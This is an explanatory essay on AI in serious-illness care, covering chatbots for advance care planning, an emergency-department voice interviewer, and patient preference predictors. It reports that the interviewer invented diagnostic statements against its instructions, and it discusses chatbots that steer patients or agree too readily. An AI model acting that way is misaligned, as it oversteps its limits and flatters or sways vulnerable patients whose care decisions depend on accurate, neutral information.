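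Twelve people aged 26 to 73 used the site both with and without the chatbots. They wrote an average of 358 words with the chatbots and 88 without, and 11 of the 12 preferred the site with them. The chatbots let people explain their answers in their own words, which users of MyCare, the tablet tool from Ottawa, had wanted to do. But some of the extra words were presumably replies to extra questions, so the higher word count doesn't show that people understood their own values any better.

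A few reactions were less favourable. One participant felt hurried by the chatbot and thought more deeply without it. Another lost confidence after realising how little they understood about the options, which may be a good result if the confidence was misplaced. In a separate usability test, one person wanted to skip ahead but didn't, explaining, "I feel bad not responding when the website has already answered me." Patients who feel obliged to reply may state preferences they don't have.

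### Practice for clinicians

In *A Large Language Model–Driven System for Advance Care Planning Training* (2026), Tan, Tang and colleagues built a system for Chinese health workers. One part teaches the principles of advance care planning. Another plays a patient or relative and gradually reveals the person's circumstances as the trainee talks. A third gives feedback on what the trainee did well and badly.

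Real conversations about dying are private and hard to collect, so the researchers had an LLM, GPT-4o, write 4,364 teaching dialogues and 671 practice cases from published research and policy documents. They used this training material to adapt two other models and compared six versions, some adapted and some not.

Eleven experts, mostly nurses and academics, rated the versions without knowing which was which. The adapted versions did better on most measures, but the experts rated only five teaching dialogues, ten role-plays and three feedback reports. GPT-4o also scored the versions, but it had written the training material, so its scores may be biased towards text that resembles its own.

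The study had no trainees, so it can't show whether practising with the system makes anyone better at talking to patients. Human coaching didn't measurably improve oncologists' discussions in the small trial that The ASCO Post reported, which is a reason not to assume that practising with software would. Clinicians can rehearse with software as often as they like without upsetting a patient, but they might get good at talking to GPT-4o's simulated dying patients, who may be more articulate and forgiving than real ones.

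### Summarising what the patient said

Ekbote and colleagues had a model summarise notes that clinicians had already written. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* (2026) instead starts from the conversation, before a clinician has decided what to leave out. The researchers asked ten patients and eight clinicians in south-west England what a summary should contain. Patients wanted it to cover their daily routines, the people who support them, recent losses or strains, and their values and preferences. Clinicians wanted much of the same information in a short, structured form.

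Eight clinicians wrote reference summaries of 88 recorded consultations about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The researchers used 16 of the consultations to refine a prompt and had five LLMs summarise the other 72. None of the LLMs did as well as the clinicians.

One of the measures, ROUGE-L, depends on how many words two summaries share in the same order:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in one summary + words in the other)

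The best model scored only 0.206 out of 1, but the measure can be badly misleading because it rewards shared words, even when the meaning differs. Suppose a clinician writes, "She wants to keep a clear head for June." The paraphrase "Mental clarity at the graduation matters most to her" scores 0.11, because the two sentences share only the word "to". "She no longer wants to keep a clear head for June" scores 0.90, although it reverses the meaning. The researchers therefore also had two reviewers compare the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They marked a summary down for inventing details or leaving out what the patient had said about her life.

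All five models were small because the researchers chose ones they could run on their own equipment. The recordings were sensitive, and their institution restricted sending such data elsewhere. Larger models may well do better, but a hospital with the same rules couldn't simply switch to one.

Each consultation contained between 0 and 16 statements about the patient's life, values or concerns. When there were none, a good summary would record that nobody discussed the patient's values.

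### An AI interviewer in the emergency department

Most of the communication research that Zaidi and colleagues describe uses software to find, record or prompt conversations between people. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) tested software that holds the conversation itself. The system, ED GOAL-AI, speaks to patients through a tablet and asks what a good day looks like, what they understand about their medical problems, and what matters most to them about future care. It then asks whether they have told the people closest to them what care they would accept, and what would be most important if time became short.

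The researchers trained a small LLM on 500 artificial conversations based on real transcripts. It can ask up to two follow-up questions when an answer is short or unclear. The researchers instructed it not to give a diagnosis, a prognosis or treatment advice. They also slowed its speech by 10% and made it wait longer when a patient paused.

They tested it with 55 patients whose average age was 74. Only 20 qualified because of a serious illness, and the other 35 because they were at least 70, so the results may not apply to people as ill as the woman in the oncology clinic. All the patients spoke English and could consent, and 89% were white. A researcher stayed with each patient, and a doctor trained in serious illness conversations was available if anyone became distressed.

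Forty-nine patients finished the interview, which took 4.5 minutes on average, and 46 found it acceptable. Four interviews ended because of technical problems. In one of them, the system made up diagnostic statements despite its instructions. Smit Desai, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the response was "not very nice" and that the team had to stop the conversation (*This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care*, 2026).

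The researchers traced these problems to how the system stored the earlier part of a conversation. All four had occurred in the first 23 interviews, and none occurred after the repair. If the repair came right after the 23rd interview, the next 32 interviews had no failures, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. At that rate, a hospital that interviewed 1,000 patients a year would have about 90 failures, so it would want much stronger evidence that the system is reliable.

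Patients rated ED GOAL-AI 4.25 out of 5 and their doctors 4.49 for how well they felt heard and understood. The difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to show that the two were equal. The comparison is also odd, because patients rated ED GOAL-AI on a few minutes of questions about their values and their doctors on whatever care they had given that day.

The study had no control group and measured only acceptability, feasibility and feeling heard. It can't show whether the answers were accurate, whether a doctor read them, or whether they changed anyone's treatment. *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults* (Ouchi, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version, in which nurses talk to patients through a tablet, in a randomised trial. Rahman and colleagues cite that work as evidence that such programmes can substantially increase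 the documentation of patients' goals. Since patients talk to a tablet in both versions, researchers could fairly easily randomise them to the nurse, the software or usual care.

Companies are already going ahead without such trials. Koda says its voice agent, Ella, holds goals-of-care conversations by phone day and night, writes patients' preferences directly into their records and passes harder conversations to a human. The company's description is not evidence that Ella works.

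### Which steps need a clinician

The table follows the order of the conversation guide from Ariadne Labs. Its entries are judgements based on these studies and on what each step requires, and better evidence could change some of them.

| Step | Who could do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ask permission | Software | It only has to accept a "no" and pass it on |
| Ask what the patient understands | Software, with checks | A clinician has to correct false beliefs |
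| Ask how much she wants to know | Software, with checks | The question can itself suggest bad news, and her answer may change |
| Give a prognosis | Clinician | Somebody has to judge how much to say and deal with the effects |
| Ask about goals and worries | Software, with checks | Stock phrases need follow-up questions |
| Ask what she would go through for more time | Software, with checks | Her answer may depend on the prognosis |
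| Ask what her family knows | Software | The answer is mostly factual |
| Recommend a plan | Clinician | It needs medical judgement and someone responsible for the result |
| Write up the conversation | Software, with checks | The patient should correct it first |
| Respond to acute distress, at any point | Clinician | The patient may need more than words |

A future model might estimate survival better than most doctors, but that wouldn't make it the right one to tell a patient her prognosis. She may want to stop the conversation halfway through, or ask whether the clinic will still look after her. A doctor can answer that question and change her treatment the same day.

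ED GOAL-AI asks about goals without discussing prognosis, so a patient who mistakenly thinks the next drug will cure her will answer on that basis. The software can't correct her without breaking its own rules. It should pass her exact words to the clinician and mark her goals as provisional until she and the clinician have talked.

ED GOAL-AI's script also omits the question about what the patient would be willing to go through for more time. So an interview with the woman considering second-line chemotherapy could go smoothly and still leave her oncologist unsure whether to recommend the drug.

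When some seriously ill patients in the Boston study became tearful, ED GOAL-AI replied with phrases such as "I completely understand". Clinicians learn to say something like "I can only imagine" instead, which doesn't claim to share the patient's experience. Better wording would help, but the design made the problem worse because the system turned speech into text before the LLM processed it, so the LLM had no direct information about tears or a shaking voice.

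Safeguards also depend on when staff are available. *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial with 60 relatives of people in six Hong Kong care homes, due to start recruiting in September 2026. Relatives can use the chatbot at any hour. It is prompted not to give clinical advice and to direct anyone in distress to a nurse, and staff will read every conversation daily. But the nurse works only from nine to six on weekdays, so a relative who becomes distressed on a Friday night could wait until Monday to talk to her. For seriously ill patients, it would be safer to offer the interview only when a clinician can step in.

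Hospitals could also limit what the software can say. A chatbot that uses only prewritten sentences can't invent a diagnosis. LLMs compose their own replies, which makes them more flexible but introduces new and greater risks, according to the review *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*. As a compromise, clinicians could write the questions and follow-ups and let the LLM choose which one comes next.

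### Handing the answers to a clinician

Suppose a chatbot had interviewed the woman in the oncology clinic a few days before her appointment in April. "Patient wants everything done, family event in June" would be a poor handover, because her oncologist might read it as consent to chemotherapy. A safer handover would look like this:

| Item | What the oncologist receives |
|---|---|
| When and how | 9 April, by phone, at home, alone |
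| Question | What matters most to you about your medical care? |
| Her words | "Do everything." Then: "June. My grandson graduates on the 14th." |
| Summary | Wants to be at the graduation |
| Still uncertain | Whether "everything" includes the new drug, and what side effects she would accept |
| Not asked | Resuscitation |
| Her correction | Added that she wants to be at home until then |
| For the clinician | Discuss the drug before she decides. She asked whether the clinic would keep seeing her |

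Her own words come before the summary so the oncologist can notice if the two don't match. If she agreed to a recording, each quotation could link to the moment she said it, which would also expose transcription errors. The "not asked" line keeps anyone from mistaking silence about resuscitation for a choice.

Asking a busy doctor to check the summary isn't enough. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which primary care doctors reviewed AI-written messages to patients that contained errors. More than half missed at least one error, and 35% to 45% sent faulty messages unchanged. Those doctors could at least compare the messages with medical facts, but a doctor who wasn't at the interview is even less likely to notice that the software has misreported a patient's wishes.

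The patient can better spot such errors, so the software should read the summary back to her before anyone else relies on it. It should then ask "What should I change?", which makes it easier to object than "Is that right?" She may say yes to the latter out of politeness, particularly if she already feels bad about not answering a website. Her oncologist should open the appointment with what she said and ask whether it still holds, and no one should write a medical order based on the interview alone.

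### Time and candour

The best argument for an AI interviewer is that the alternative is often no conversation. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which only 37% of seriously ill older adults had discussed their goals with a doctor. Emergency doctors often spend four to ten minutes with each patient, according to Desai, while the full conversation guide can take more than 20.

ED GOAL-AI took less than five minutes, but it didn't give a prognosis or recommend anything. Much of the time saved therefore comes from the shorter script, which a nurse could use too. The software's advantage is that it can interview several patients at once and return later to one who is asleep or in pain.

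Patients might also tell a chatbot things they would hide from a doctor. The woman in the clinic might have found it easier to tell a machine that she feared losing her oncologist's attention. PreCare's users wrote more with a chatbot than with a form, but that study didn't compare the chatbot with a clinician. The woman also needed her oncologist to promise to keep seeing her, and a chatbot can't make that promise for him.

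### Steering and agreement

Pre-marked advance directives swayed some patients' choices, and a chatbot has many more opportunities to influence someone, through which facts it mentions, which answers it follows up on and when it moves on. Dullabh and colleagues also warn that patients may mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

One PreCare user said they would probably have accepted every treatment without the chatbots. After learning from them that cardiopulmonary resuscitation fails more often than it works, the user refused every treatment. That fact may have corrected a serious misunderstanding, but it concerned only one of the treatments and couldn't show whether, for example, a feeding tube would be worth having. We can't tell from a single case whether the chatbots informed this person or pushed them.

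Human conversations have the same problem. A social worker told Hsu and colleagues about someone who said nothing during a consultation and chose to receive all treatments. The person's relatives were shocked and kept asking questions until it emerged that the person wanted to die with dignity, and the person then signed a new directive. The social worker thought the questions had uncovered a real wish, but the person could also have been giving in to their family.

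The way a model presents facts affects many more people than one social worker's approach, but it is also easier to test by randomly varying the order of the facts. Researchers would need about 390 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the share who choose comfort care. A study of 12 people would miss all but very large effects.

Designers can also have a preferred answer. According to the protocol for ChatACP, families are reluctant to plan because they believe aggressive treatment is best, and they need help to "alter their perspective". The trial will count planning activities, not refusals of treatment, so a relative could do well on its measures and still want a parent to have intensive care. But the researchers should check whether the chatbot moves people's treatment preferences in one direction.

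A chatbot that never pushes back could fail patients too, by agreeing with whatever they say first. When the woman said "Do everything", her oncologist asked what she hoped everything would get her. Replying "I completely understand" would have ended the discussion there. In Hospice News' *Family Caregiving Isolation Reaches 'High Levels' Amid AI Evolution* (2026), former US Surgeon General Vivek Murthy defends this kind of "good friction" and says that pushback "actually helps us grow". He also argues that AI businesses depend on keeping people engaged, which would give them a reason to build chatbots that please users.

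Developers could test whether a chatbot agrees too easily by using simulated patients like those that Tan and colleagues built for trainees. A simulated patient might ask for every possible treatment and, two answers later, say that she never wants to go back to hospital. Developers would count how often the chatbot raised the contradiction, and how often it did so without telling her which answer to give.

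### Will it replace clinicians' time?

The Boston researchers don't want AI to hold the conversation itself. Desai says the goal isn't to replace doctors, and his colleague Hasibur Rahman describes AI as a supportive layer that could leave clinicians more time for empathy. The 11 emergency clinicians interviewed for *Balancing Efficiency and Empathy* (Zhao, Yong and colleagues, 2026) wanted AI to help gather information, guide the conversation and write it up, but worried about losing human connection and their clinical autonomy.

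But hospital managers may see software as a cheap way to supply thousands of recorded conversations if the hospital earns money or meets a target by recording them. Doctors who find a completed interview in the record may feel that the subject is closed, as they sometimes do with an advance directive. A patient might then have an early conversation with a tablet and miss the later one they would have had with a doctor.

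The National Academies, which advise the American government, scheduled two webinars on these questions for October 2026. Their *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026) raises the question of what responsibilities health systems take on when they have patients use AI tools directly, including responsibility for following up afterwards. One reasonable answer is that a hospital shouldn't count an AI interview as a goals-of-care conversation until a clinician has discussed the answers with the patient. The hospital could also track how long its clinicians spend talking with seriously ill patients before and after it introduces the software, since a drop would suggest that it is using the interviews to save on doctors.

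## What can be done when the patient cannot answer?

Suppose in May, a month after the 78-year-old woman put off her new drug, a severe stroke leaves her unconscious. Her doctors have to decide whether to put her on a ventilator, and her daughter is waiting outside. In April, her oncologist noted that she wanted a clear head for the graduation and to be at home until then. The oncologist wrote nothing about ventilators because nobody had asked the patient about them.

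Doctors usually work through three standards in order. They first follow any wishes the patient has made known, in an advance directive or in conversation. If those don't settle the question, a surrogate applies substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. If nobody can work that out, they choose whatever is in her best interests. In an acute emergency there may be no time for the second step, and doctors then go straight to best interests, as the Technical University of Munich explains in *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*

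The April note can help the daughter judge what her mother would want. Her mother might well have accepted a few days on a ventilator if it would probably return her to her old self. But if she is likely to survive unable to follow a conversation, her wish for a clear head is a reason not to use one.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should follow that decision. Researchers can test how accurately a daughter or a computer program predicts the patient's decision, but greater accuracy doesn't show who should make the final decision.

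### How often surrogates are right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* and found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 hypothetical scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Patients said whether they would want a treatment such as resuscitation, and their surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. In one scenario, a stroke had left the patient in a coma for months, dependent on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake. The question was whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stopped.

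Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin. Surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were no more accurate either, though not every study agrees. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with markedly higher accuracy. In another study, of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values with a researcher. These studies are small, but some kinds of conversation may help. Handing the decision to a doctor probably wouldn't help. The same team's follow-up article, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), reports that several studies found physicians even less accurate than surrogates.

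All of this research uses hypothetical scenarios, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient what she wants. A surrogate filling in a questionnaire isn't exhausted or grieving, so surrogates may be less accurate when making real decisions. The patient's own answer is also an unreliable standard for judging accuracy, because some patients would answer differently a month later.

Asking patients after they recover whether they approve of their care doesn't reliably show what they would have chosen, because their answer partly depends on how things turned out. *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome* found that patients mainly approved of their intensive care afterwards if they had recovered well.

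Accuracy figures can also mislead if most patients want the same thing. In a study of imagined strokes, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates were right about 192 patients, or 96%. But 195 patients wanted the drug, so guessing that every patient wanted it would have been slightly more accurate. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused it. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18.

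Surrogates' own attitudes may cause some mistakes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that people can sincerely try to follow a partner's wishes and still be influenced by how much risk they would accept themselves. The role also often causes surrogates emotional distress that lasts for months, and sometimes for years, according to a review of 40 studies reported by HealthDay.

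### Predicting from people like the patient

If relatives are wrong about what a patient would want about a third of the time, a computer program might predict it better from the preferences of similar people. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a program, the patient preference predictor, in 2014.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would build it. They would first survey a large number of people. The survey would record characteristics such as age, education and religion, along with health, values and relevant experiences, and ask which treatments people would want in various situations. A statistical model would then learn which characteristics go with which answers. For the woman who had a stroke, a doctor would enter her details and likely outcome, and the program might report that 70% of similar people would refuse the ventilator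 and 30% would want it.

Shalowitz and colleagues had already tried a very simple version in their 2007 article. Their rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule used only the patient's medical situation, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same cases.

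The researchers left out scenarios that their rule couldn't handle. The remaining scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why surrogates scored ten points higher than in the full review. Many scenarios also gave no probabilities, so the researchers had the rule predict acceptance when the wording sounded hopeful and refusal when it sounded bleak. Even so, it is striking that years of knowing the patient gave surrogates no measurable advantage.

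The daughter and the rule may be right about different patients. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 66% of decisions, and 93% of those would be correct. Their errors probably overlap, because both are likely to be wrong about someone with unusual wishes. Disagreement between them might still be a good reason for the daughter and the doctors to talk for longer.

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each person would want resuscitation. One model used only demographic data, a second used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about personal preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest.

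All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. How useful that is depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, always predicting yes would be right 65% of the time, and the model would add less than six percentage points. The model also predicted only one treatment preference, while the woman's daughter may face a dozen different decisions in a week.

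### Predicting from the patient's own words

A model based on other people will tend to mispredict the preferences of a patient who differs from them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a version based on the individual, called P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would be made by fine-tuning an ordinary LLM (training it further) on text by or about one person.

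That text could include emails, social media posts, past treatment decisions and transcripts of conversations with doctors. People could also answer questions about imagined illnesses or play games that make them choose between competing values. Developers could give medical material more influence by having the model process it more times than, say, a shopping history. The daughter would then describe the stroke and ask what her mother would want. Ideally, the model would also estimate how sure her mother would have been of that choice and how much she would have wanted her family to decide.

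But most people's emails say little about ventilators. Where the woman's writing gives no guidance, the answer will depend more on the original LLM's defaults, which differ from model to model. The answer could then sound like her but reflect a default that has nothing to do with her. Her own words can also mislead. A model trained on "Do everything" and "I'm not a quitter" might predict that she would want months on a ventilator, unless the text also included the rest of that conversation.

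In April 2026, the same group wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they hadn't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. Several experiments have tested parts of the idea.

Nolan, Balch and colleagues, in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, invented 50 patients who couldn't make decisions and wrote five sets of values for each. LLMs identified the relevant treatment for 44 of the 50 and then made recommendations. Three experts rated the recommendations, on average, 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. Short prose descriptions of the values worked better than questionnaires or numerical rankings, which is a reason to record a patient's own explanation. But the models received the values in advance, so the study tested whether they could apply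 them, which is easier than inferring them from a patient's old emails.

Two other studies had GPT-4 predict choices from earlier ones. Both used discrete-choice experiments, in which people repeatedly pick between two options that differ in several ways. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 synthetic patients from the answers of people who had had cancer. The options differed in survival, health limitations and cost. A follow-up presented in May 2026, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, used 605 synthetic patients choosing between donor kidneys. The table shows how often GPT-4 correctly predicted a choice it hadn't been shown.

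| Earlier choices shown to GPT-4 | Cancer treatment | Donor kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | 75.5% |
| 3 | not tested | 78.2% |
| 5 | 53% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 64% | not tested |
| 28 | 70.5% | not tested |

With five examples, GPT-4 was barely better than a coin toss in one study but right about four times out of five in the kidney study. Its accuracy depends a great deal on which choices it has to predict. In the kidney study, it was right 75.5% of the time after seeing just one earlier choice, and seeing four more added less than five percentage points. GPT-4 may mostly have been predicting what nearly everyone would prefer, such as a kidney that works for longer.

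Synthetic patients are also easier to predict than real ones in some ways, because a statistical formula generates their choices. They don't get frightened or change their minds after talking to a relative. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, but there would still be no real patient to check their predictions against.

An LLM may not be the best tool for predicting a patient's preferences. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had models predict people's views on which patient should receive a kidney. Showing LLMs 20 of a person's earlier decisions hardly improved their predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82.4% of the time when people had to choose one of the patients, and 76.1% when they could be undecided. These were judgements about strangers, so they don't show how well either method would predict what people want for themselves.

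Newer systems question people while they can still answer. P4-DT, described in an August 2026 preprint, takes users through varied dilemmas. In Singapore, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a similar "patient co-pilot" that learns how someone's priorities shift between situations and shows which values led to each suggestion. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, but NUS Medicine doesn't say how many people took part. The figure would also mean less if participants saw the system's suggestion before choosing, because people can easily agree with a plausible answer they have just read.

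### Does an accurate prediction respect the patient?

Some critics would object to a predictor even if it were usually right. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains why they object to using population data. They think a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values, not her age or social class. If doctors withheld the ventilator because most women of 78 would refuse it, they would be relying on a reason she might never have accepted.

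P4 answers part of this objection because it uses what the patient said and did. Critics reply that software can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues think this holds software to a higher standard than people, since nobody accuses a daughter of disrespect for reporting her mother's stated wishes without fully understanding the reasons for them. This is a good reply, but only a partial one. The daughter is passing on an answer her mother gave, while P4 would produce one the patient never gave, so people have more reason to ask where it came from.

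Patients may also care how others find out what they want. Someone might accept a prediction based on a medical questionnaire but hate software reading her messages to her grandson. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse P4 or choose which data it may use. This works for people who think about it in advance, but many may not, just as most don't complete advance directives. For people who never gave permission, Earp and colleagues list several options, including asking the surrogate, but don't choose between them.

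Using a prediction while the patient can still correct it would avoid much of this difficulty. Earp and colleagues discuss having P4 draft an advance directive for the patient to edit. Once she has read and changed it, the document records her own decisions. But the draft's answers might sway her, as forms with answers already marked swayed some patients in Halpern's trials. It would be safer to have her answer first and then show her where the prediction differs.

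### Who should have the final say?

Shalowitz and colleagues describe three ways to use a predictor: to inform the surrogate, to replace the surrogate, or to do whichever of these the patient chose in advance. The choice among them depends on whether getting the decision right matters more than who makes it.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had chosen what they thought was best for the patient. Some participants feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the software would be biased against minorities. The fear of bias has some basis. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*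 (2025) warns that medical records often contain too little about what marginalised patients want, so a model trained on them would have less information for predicting those patients' preferences.

Patients may care less about family control than their families do. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. That information is true, but hearing it prompts people to value accuracy. The patients might have answered differently after hearing about a predictor's mistakes.

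The daughter has a role for reasons besides her ability to predict her mother's choice. She can question the doctors, tell them that her mother's "everything" meant June, and notice when the situation changes. She also has to live with the decision. But if her task is to choose as her mother would have, she shouldn't ignore good evidence of what that choice would be, whether from an old letter or a statistical model.

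### The decisions that come up in intensive care

Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, point out that nobody has brought a predictor into clinical use in the 18 years since the idea appeared. They blame the way predictors are designed more than the ethical objections to them. They think developers have treated predictors as sophisticated advance directives that produce a few general preferences and apply them regardless of the setting, the time available or the people involved.

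Göcking, Gloeckler and colleagues (2023), in *A case for preference-sensitive decision timelines to aid shared decision-making*, argue for mapping decision points over the course of treatment, so that clinicians and surrogates know when the patient's values matter. Their example is intensive care after a severe brain injury. On the first day after the woman's stroke, nobody may know whether she will wake up. A prediction that she would refuse life support if she were permanently unable to communicate doesn't tell her daughter whether to allow a ventilator for three days to find out. A week later, the daughter may face a decision about a longer-term breathing tube, with a clearer prognosis but less chance of a quick recovery.

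A supporter of P4 could reply that the daughter can ask it a new question every day, but that would help only if the model can handle uncertain outcomes and temporary treatment. Most tests so far have used clear-cut choices with stated outcomes. A more useful test would follow real decisions in intensive care and record whether the prediction arrived in time, whether it addressed the choice at hand, and whether it made the surrogate's job easier or harder.

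### When a prediction can help

A prediction may be worth consulting when the patient can't take part, her known wishes don't settle the question and her surrogate wants help. The surrogate should give her own view first, because a confident answer from a computer could easily influence it. She should then see how uncertain the prediction is and what evidence it is based on. A note the patient wrote in March saying she never wanted the treatment deserves much more weight than the fact that people her age usually refuse it. Predictions could help most when a patient has no surrogate, but then nobody knows her well enough to spot a mistake.

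None of this applies to a patient who can answer. At the accuracy reported so far, a prediction would be wrong for roughly one patient in four, and a short conversation could correct it. Asking also lets her learn about the options, form a preference if she doesn't have one, or suggest something nobody had thought of. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't be her consent, and she has the right to decide for herself, including in ways that people who know her wouldn't expect.

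Clinicians therefore need to make sure a patient can't answer before they turn to her daughter or a program. A stroke can take away someone's speech without taking away her understanding, and confusion often comes and goes. If the woman wakes on the third day and can nod, point or squeeze a hand reliably, her doctors should find out whether she understands the choice and, if she does, ask her.
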